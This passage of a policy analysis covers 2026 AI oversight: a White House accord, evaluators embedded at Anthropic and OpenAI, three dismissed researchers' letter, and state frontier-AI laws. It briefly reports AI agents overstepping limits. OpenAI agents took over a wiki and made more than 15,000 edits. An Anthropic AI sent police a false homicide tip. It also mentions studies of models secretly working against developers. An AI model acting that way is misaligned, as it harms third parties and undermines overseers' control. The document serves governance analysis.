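Seventeen days later, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four things each company agreed to have:

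- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure problems are fixed.

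The last item would give all six companies something like the SSC, though the accord does not require the committee to have the power to halt a release. The third item falls well short of what Amodei and Altman had promised, because it sets no level of access and gives the auditor no right to publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different quality.

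Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year. They will also have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

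### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's staff started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

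On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They had read a private version of the risk report and extensive other data, so the review is good evidence that inside access lets an outsider test a company's account of itself.

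The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), even more directly supports the claim that insiders see evidence that outsiders miss. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so nobody working only from public sources could have used it. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

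It also means that readers can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions and that METR is allowed to say when redactions affect them. But only people who have seen the missing passages can judge whether Anthropic removed only trade secrets. Even with access, METR couldn't settle every question, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

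Outsiders sometimes find problems without inside access, as Hugging Face did in July. Nolan reports that researchers later uncovered an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Harm that reaches other people's computers may be easier to spot from outside, while an inside assessor has a better chance of finding the cause or catching a failure before it hurts anyone.

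### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
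| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the reasoning those models write out before they answer. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts of past runs and the company's safety documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

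Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them, including for conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution against spies, but it also lets OpenAI help choose its own assessors.

Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC, which Transluce can also approach directly. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI has the right to request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

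The tightest restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. A major reason for placing assessors inside a company is to examine models that outsiders can't reach, but the public will learn nothing specific about those models. The SSC will receive the complete findings. This partly fixes one of the committee's main weaknesses by giving it a report on OpenAI's testing that OpenAI's managers did not write.

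Under its terms, Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### How far the pilot falls short of the pledge

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

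The last limit may be the most serious. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the July attack. An assessor who could read only test results and safety documents might never have learned of those concerns.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

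Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but he concludes that it breaks Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. Both points seem right. The pilot plausibly satisfies the accord, which asked for much less than the pledge.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks closer to the original promise, but Anthropic also has conflicts of interest to manage. Under its criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

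Among OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire's independence is the most obviously in question. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in favour of its independence. Assessors who work unpaid for six weeks or a few months avoid depending on the company for money, but permanent oversight of several companies needs steadier funding.

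### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

In October, between Altman's pledge and the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July attack. Jasmine Wang had co-led work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. A week after their dismissal, the three wrote to the SSC and two other groups with safety responsibilities. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders.

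The letter quotes no official reason for the dismissals. Instead it answers accusations then in circulation:

- The three deny being the source of a leak to the news site *The Information* about model designs that would be harder to monitor.
- Korbak and Balesni had dealt with outside organisations, but the letter maintains that this was part of their jobs. OpenAI was still writing its rules for such contacts during the July investigation.
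- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes.
- They had also heard rumours about a memo shared at board level, which they believe rested on a mistake and which nobody had raised with them.

This is one side's account, and OpenAI may have evidence that would make the dismissals look more reasonable. A company that expects its staff to share sensitive material with outsiders also needs to know that the staff will respect its limits.

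The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors "much more limited access and scope". The work with METR continued, but the pilot's access was much narrower than Altman had promised. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups. A list of approved employees is clear, but it is about the most restrictive way to meet that request. There is no public evidence that the dismissals led to the pilot's restrictions, and worry about leaks could explain both the dismissals and the restrictions.

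The episode shows how much of an assessor's information depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI chooses the documents, approves the people an assessor can speak to freely and can dismiss employees whose contacts it thinks went too far. Even generous written terms would help less if staff were afraid to speak up, as some of Boeing's certification staff were. Braithwaite wanted insiders to have a legal duty to report some disputes to the regulator, whereas Korbak and his colleagues had to argue that their contacts with outsiders were allowed at all.

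The SSC probably had some contact with such people, since Balesni says he had discussed his work with board members. But the letter put the committee in an awkward position, because Transluce can appeal to it when OpenAI refuses access, and the three were asking it to protect the same kind of cooperation from the same managers.

### Assessors, trustees and committee members

| | Embedded assessor | Anthropic trustee | SSC member |
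|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the company agrees to, from selected files to employee-like access | Information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, with exceptions | The chair gets what the company regularly gives its directors, plus anything else it tells them about AI safety |
| Power | None over releases or directors | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
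| Money | METR and Transluce take no payment; Anthropic pays Accenture | No financial stake in Anthropic | Most members also sit on the commercial company's board |
| Public statements | Publishes findings, subject to redaction | Few, including two pages in Anthropic's annual report | Little beyond the chair's court testimony |

An assessor is much better placed than a trustee to discover that a safety test is unreliable, but can do little about it except tell people. A committee member, who can stop the release, may never hear about the test. The two roles work best together, as they should when Transluce sends its full report to the SSC. The committee could not then plausibly deny being told about a problem described in the report, and California's lawyers could ask what it did next.

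### Groundwork for a law, or a replacement

Voluntary access could make a legal requirement easier to write. Lawmakers could see which kinds of access proved useful, what they cost and whether secrets leaked. Transluce will document its working conditions using an AI Evaluator Forum standard that a statute could adopt. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

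Assessors can also increase demand for regulation by publishing alarming findings. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic raised concerns that companies were close to letting AI build more powerful AI without human involvement, and that some in the field called for new regulation. No public statement by the Trust or the SSC appears to have had a similar effect.

There are also good reasons to expect the accord to take the place of a law. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Like the 2023 White House commitments, the accord is also a modest promise shared by many of the best-known companies. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest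 that such promises can weaken demand for strict rules. But Trump opposed federal legislation anyway, so the accord may not have replaced any bill that was about to pass.

For now, voluntary access would look much the same from outside whether it was groundwork for regulation or a replacement for it, but lawmakers' behaviour could help to show which it is. If they copy the accord's terms into a bill and make them stricter, voluntary access has helped. If opponents of bills that would place government evaluators inside companies cite the accord as a reason to wait, and undecided lawmakers then vote against those bills, voluntary access has probably done harm. The companies' lobbying would also be informative, especially on any clause that took away their control over access or redactions.

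The terms of access will also change over time, and those changes may provide the earliest evidence. Altman made his promise during an uproar over the July attack, and two months later OpenAI was offering much less. If Transluce gets the deeper access that OpenAI says it intends to provide in early 2027, the pilot will look like a cautious first step. If access stays narrow or lapses once public attention fades, lawmakers will have good reason to require deeper access.

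## What lawmakers and companies did while the bodies existed

The European Union and three American states have adopted binding rules for frontier AI developers since Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, so oversight bodies inside one or two companies did not stop legislatures from acting. But the rules might have been stricter or come sooner without those bodies, so the wording of the laws and the arguments companies made during drafting also matter.

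### Binding rules adopted since 2023

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet those duties, and CIO Dive reports that OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use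 internally. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. That power could matter a great deal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want the same role in AI.

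Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It was the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Rules | What they require of internal governance | Treatment of embedded bodies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories give oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body | Relies on them, but lets the company choose which |
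| California's SB 53 | Developers describe their governance practices and pass staff warnings to directors | Neither requires nor mentions them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers publish details of their internal governance | Leaves them to the company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, plus an outside audit of internal controls | Leaves them to the company, but an auditor may examine them |

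### What the laws change inside a company

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring an embedded oversight body, since a developer without a suitable one must create it to follow the Code. OpenAI already had the SSC, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy it wrote to comply with these laws, makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing serious risks for EU purposes. Managers present material updates of the policy to both that board and the SSC. OpenAI has therefore met a legal demand for oversight mainly through the Irish board rather than the SSC, which two attorneys general had strengthened.

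SB 53 requires a developer to describe its "internal governance practices" but sets no standard for them, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak committee.

A less noticed part of SB 53 may do more for embedded bodies. It requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously and to share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This would give part-time overseers who otherwise hear mostly from managers a second source of information. The reports should also reach the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, because OpenAI has agreed to give him whatever it regularly shares with its directors. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Trust would receive the reports, but the trustees would probably have to ask for them.

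SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate it. Anthropic's trustees do not clearly fit any of these categories, so an employee who wrote to a trustee might have weaker protection than one who wrote to the state. Adding oversight bodies to the list would be a simple way to make the law and the Trust support each other.

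Through its audits, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* could reveal more about these bodies than any other current law. From 2028, an auditor must assess a large developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out its framework have enough power. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

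Under the Illinois law, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can insist that the auditor review them at its offices and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted. A thorough auditor might ask how often the SSC had delayed a model or what information the Trust had requested, but the law doesn't specifically require those questions.

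SB 53 also does not require companies to report some very serious near misses, a gap that a well-informed internal body could help to fill. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack on Hugging Face may have met none of these definitions.

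### A legislature's own reasons for acting

In SB 53, California's legislators found that the major developers had already made voluntarily publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice". But they also found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient to protect the public, so they made reporting mandatory.

This is good evidence that voluntary action can support law. But legislators copied safety frameworks, which they could read, rather than oversight bodies, whose work is mostly private.

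The findings written into laws are also a biased sample of what lawmakers think. A legislature that decides voluntary measures are enough doesn't pass a law explaining why, so evidence that these measures prevented regulation is more likely to appear in vetoes, failed bills and abandoned drafts.

### Washington's preference for company committees

The federal government has mostly tried to limit regulation. President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Trump has no interest in new regulations and has instead endorsed a framework under which AI companies regulate themselves.

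Under the September 2026 accord, a framework signed by six companies, the companies promised to undergo outside audits and to have board committees receive the results. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions, and concludes that self-regulation has become state policy.

A statute would normally send an auditor's findings to a public agency, which could then order changes. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board receives the findings and can order the changes. This is probably the closest that any official document on frontier AI comes to displacement, since a government has put embedded bodies where a regulator could have been. The accord does not show that the Trust or the SSC persuaded the government to do this. Trump opposed regulation for other reasons,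 and several of the companies had no such committee when they signed.

The preference for self-regulation has also had limits. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. VandeHei and Allen report that the White House then told AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". The demand applied to Anthropic and its competitors even though Anthropic had the Trust throughout. But a White House statement is much easier to withdraw than a statute.

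*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. It would therefore leave the most room for companies' own policies and the bodies that supervise them.
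- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SSC could still say no, but its approval would no longer be enough.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others. The evaluators would do some of the work of today's embedded assessors without needing an invitation.

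All three would add a public decision-maker above the company's own overseers. None would have to abolish them, and a government evaluator who found a problem might well want an SSC that could act on it the same day.

### The arguments companies made to lawmakers

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and that its charter committed it to safety. A direct case of deflection would go further, with a company telling lawmakers that its trust or committee makes a statute unnecessary. Altman instead asked for more law, including a licensing agency for the most powerful models. OpenAI's structure may have made him seem more trustworthy, but he did not offer it as a replacement for regulation.

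OpenAI took a different position in August 2024, when it wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. It argued mainly that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill could drive companies and engineers out of California. The SSC was then three months old and still included Altman, so its existence would have been a poor argument against the bill.

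Caputo attributed the veto partly to arguments for self-regulation. But in his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. Both accounts could be right, since governors don't always publish all their reasons.

In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that AI companies should get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That August it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both proposals offered voluntary cooperation with governments in exchange for fewer binding state rules, which is a fairly plain form of deflection. But OpenAI did not base its case on the SSC.

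Companies also use their legal structure as a credential in court. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that xAI, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, kept describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation after it had given up that status. This supports the charge of legitimation, because xAI was claiming the reputation of a public-minded structure it no longer had. It is not evidence of deflection, though, because no lawmaker was deciding on a bill.

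These documents suggest that companies wanting less state law mostly pointed to voluntary cooperation and argued for national rules. This evidence is weaker than it might seem because lobbyists do much of their work in private meetings, where an adviser could tell a governor's staff that "these companies already have safety boards" without leaving a public record.

### Developers with and without oversight bodies

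If companies created embedded bodies mainly to avoid regulation, the companies that have them might be expected to oppose regulation most. Two early disputes allow a rough comparison.

| Developer | Embedded body for AI | SB 1047 in 2024 | EU Code in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
| OpenAI | The SSC | Opposed | Signed |
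| Google | None comparable | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | None comparable | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| xAI | None comparable | Its founder, Elon Musk, backed the bill | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

The pattern does not fit the critics' prediction. Anthropic was more favourable to both sets of rules than Meta was, and Musk, who had no oversight body to offer instead, supported the strict California bill. The pattern doesn't fit the opposite theory either, since OpenAI had a safety committee and sided with Google and Meta against SB 1047. Five companies are far too few to separate the effect of a trust or committee from the views of the people running the company.

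Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. The endorsement was consistent with its public statements, but also with its interests, since the law mostly required competitors to do what Anthropic already did.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, makes the company's position harder to summarise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than passing no bill. A company can therefore support a federal statute that leaves the public with less legal protection overall. It is not publicly known whether the trustees read or discussed the draft.

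### The AI Now Institute's case

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against relying on corporate structure. Lévesque wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. It compares three companies that all promise to benefit humanity. Google's parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI moved from a nonprofit to a PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with the Trust. If structure strongly constrained conduct, the three should behave differently when safety and profit conflict. Lévesque concludes that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

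The reason is the cost of building AI. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company that must keep raising money has to keep investors interested, whatever commitments are in its charter. Listing on a stock exchange should add to that pressure.

Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of public benefit corporations "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing" aimed at regulators and the public. To show that it worked on regulators, critics would need evidence that a regulator took the corporate form as a sign of responsibility and held back because of it. That is much harder to establish than the companies' wish to look responsible.

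The AI Now Institute also proposes ways to hold the companies to their missions. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an advance summary, names shareholder activism and the extra accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. For instance, investors who lost money could sue if Anthropic's prospectus misdescribed the Trust's powers, which gives the company a good reason to describe the Trust accurately.

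Securities law and shareholder resolutions both have limits. Securities law mainly protects investors, so it does little when neglecting safety harms the public but makes shareholders richer. At Anthropic, activists could embarrass the company with a resolution on the Trust, but they could not pass one against the founders' wishes. OpenAI is not yet publicly listed, though Not For Private Gain cites reports that it plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

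Supporters can reply to Lévesque by citing Kolter's testimony about the SSC's delays. Three companies in the same market may also behave alike most of the time even if one occasionally stops a dangerous release. Comparing their general conduct would miss that difference, which might matter most. But the public knows so little about the delays that this reply shows only that structure can have some effect.

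Even if Lévesque is entirely right, that would be evidence that the structures were weak, not that they displaced external regulation, unless legislators wrongly believed the structures worked.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

A statute can also change what companies promise voluntarily. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was its main safety policy when SB 53 passed. In May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires.

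Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "a narrower, weaker version" of the older one. A closer comparison gives a more mixed result.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation of people | Left to other policies | Covered, though the approach is exploratory |
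| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered, with safeguards required during development at the highest danger level | Covered in some cases |
| Highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit rule to halt development |
| Outside testing | Promised if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Fine in California for breaking it | None directly | Up to $1 million per violation |

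The critics are right about the rule on halting development and about internal models, which are very important after the July attack. They pay less attention to where the newer document is broader, including its much lower threshold for harm. The documents also differ less on outside testing than they seem to, because under the older promise OpenAI decides when testing is needed. Not For Private Gain criticizes the newer document for dropping the Safety Advisory Group's specific responsibilities, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group even under the older one.

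OpenAI's model Astra shows why the missing rule matters. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated it in *Path to Astra* as the first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. The newer framework defines its top level for cyberattacks in almost the same words. The older framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, while the newer one only bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

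OpenAI took the older rule into account. It slowed some of its work in August and announced new monitoring. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of that monitoring at about 20% of computing power. But California can't directly fine OpenAI for breaking a rule that appears only in its voluntary policy.

SB 53 makes a company liable for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. If a developer breaks a safety promise in its legal framework, it could be fined up to $1 million. If it expects to break the promise, it can move it to a separate voluntary document and risk no fine under that provision. The developer must publish a reason for any material change to the framework, but no agency has to accept the reason. Braithwaite's scheme of enforced self-regulation would have prevented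 this, because an agency had to approve each company's rules.

Earlier in 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws by releasing another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no evidence that this dispute led OpenAI to write a separate legal document, but it would have reminded company lawyers that ambitious promises can now be expensive.

OpenAI (2026) gave a more favourable explanation when it announced the newer framework, writing that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. Keeping two documents could lead a company to promise more, since it wouldn't risk a fine each time it fell short of the voluntary one. The law still partly covers the voluntary policy, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made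 in good faith.

The state enforces the legal document, while it falls mainly to the SSC and the rest of OpenAI's board to hold managers to the extra promises in the voluntary one. If the SSC did that reliably, it would add protection beyond the law. Otherwise, OpenAI could keep the reputation of the stronger voluntary policy while answering to the state mainly for the legal one.

### Why new laws do not disprove displacement

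Lawmakers in California and New York had supported stronger measures than the ones that became law. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which contains neither provision. The first audits required by any state will begin in Illinois in 2028, two years after California's would have.

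New York's bill also became weaker after the legislature passed it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final version also dropped the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

These changes show that stricter laws were politically possible, since two legislatures had passed them, but not that embedded bodies caused the changes. Hochul's amendments brought New York's law closer to SB 53, and both governors had to consider an industry that brings their states jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI's campaign for national rules is also a more likely cause than the Trust or the SSC.

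Even a small effect on California's law could have spread to other states. An Illinois framework must cover the same ten topics that California requires, and New York amended its law to match California's more closely. If voluntary oversight contributed even slightly to the veto of SB 1047, it may have weakened the model that other states later copied. Improvements could spread the same way. If one state amended its law to require oversight bodies to report their decisions, several others might soon do the same.

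The passage of a modest law is very weak evidence of whether displacement occurred. In a hypothetical case where oversight bodies have no effect on legislation, a strict law has a 40% chance of passing, a modest one 50%, and no law 10%. If the bodies do displace law, the chances are 30%, 58% and 12%. Someone who began with a 50% belief in displacement and then saw a modest law pass should raise it to only about 54%. These figures are invented, but modest laws would be common in either case, so critics and supporters can both point to SB 53 without contradicting the evidence.
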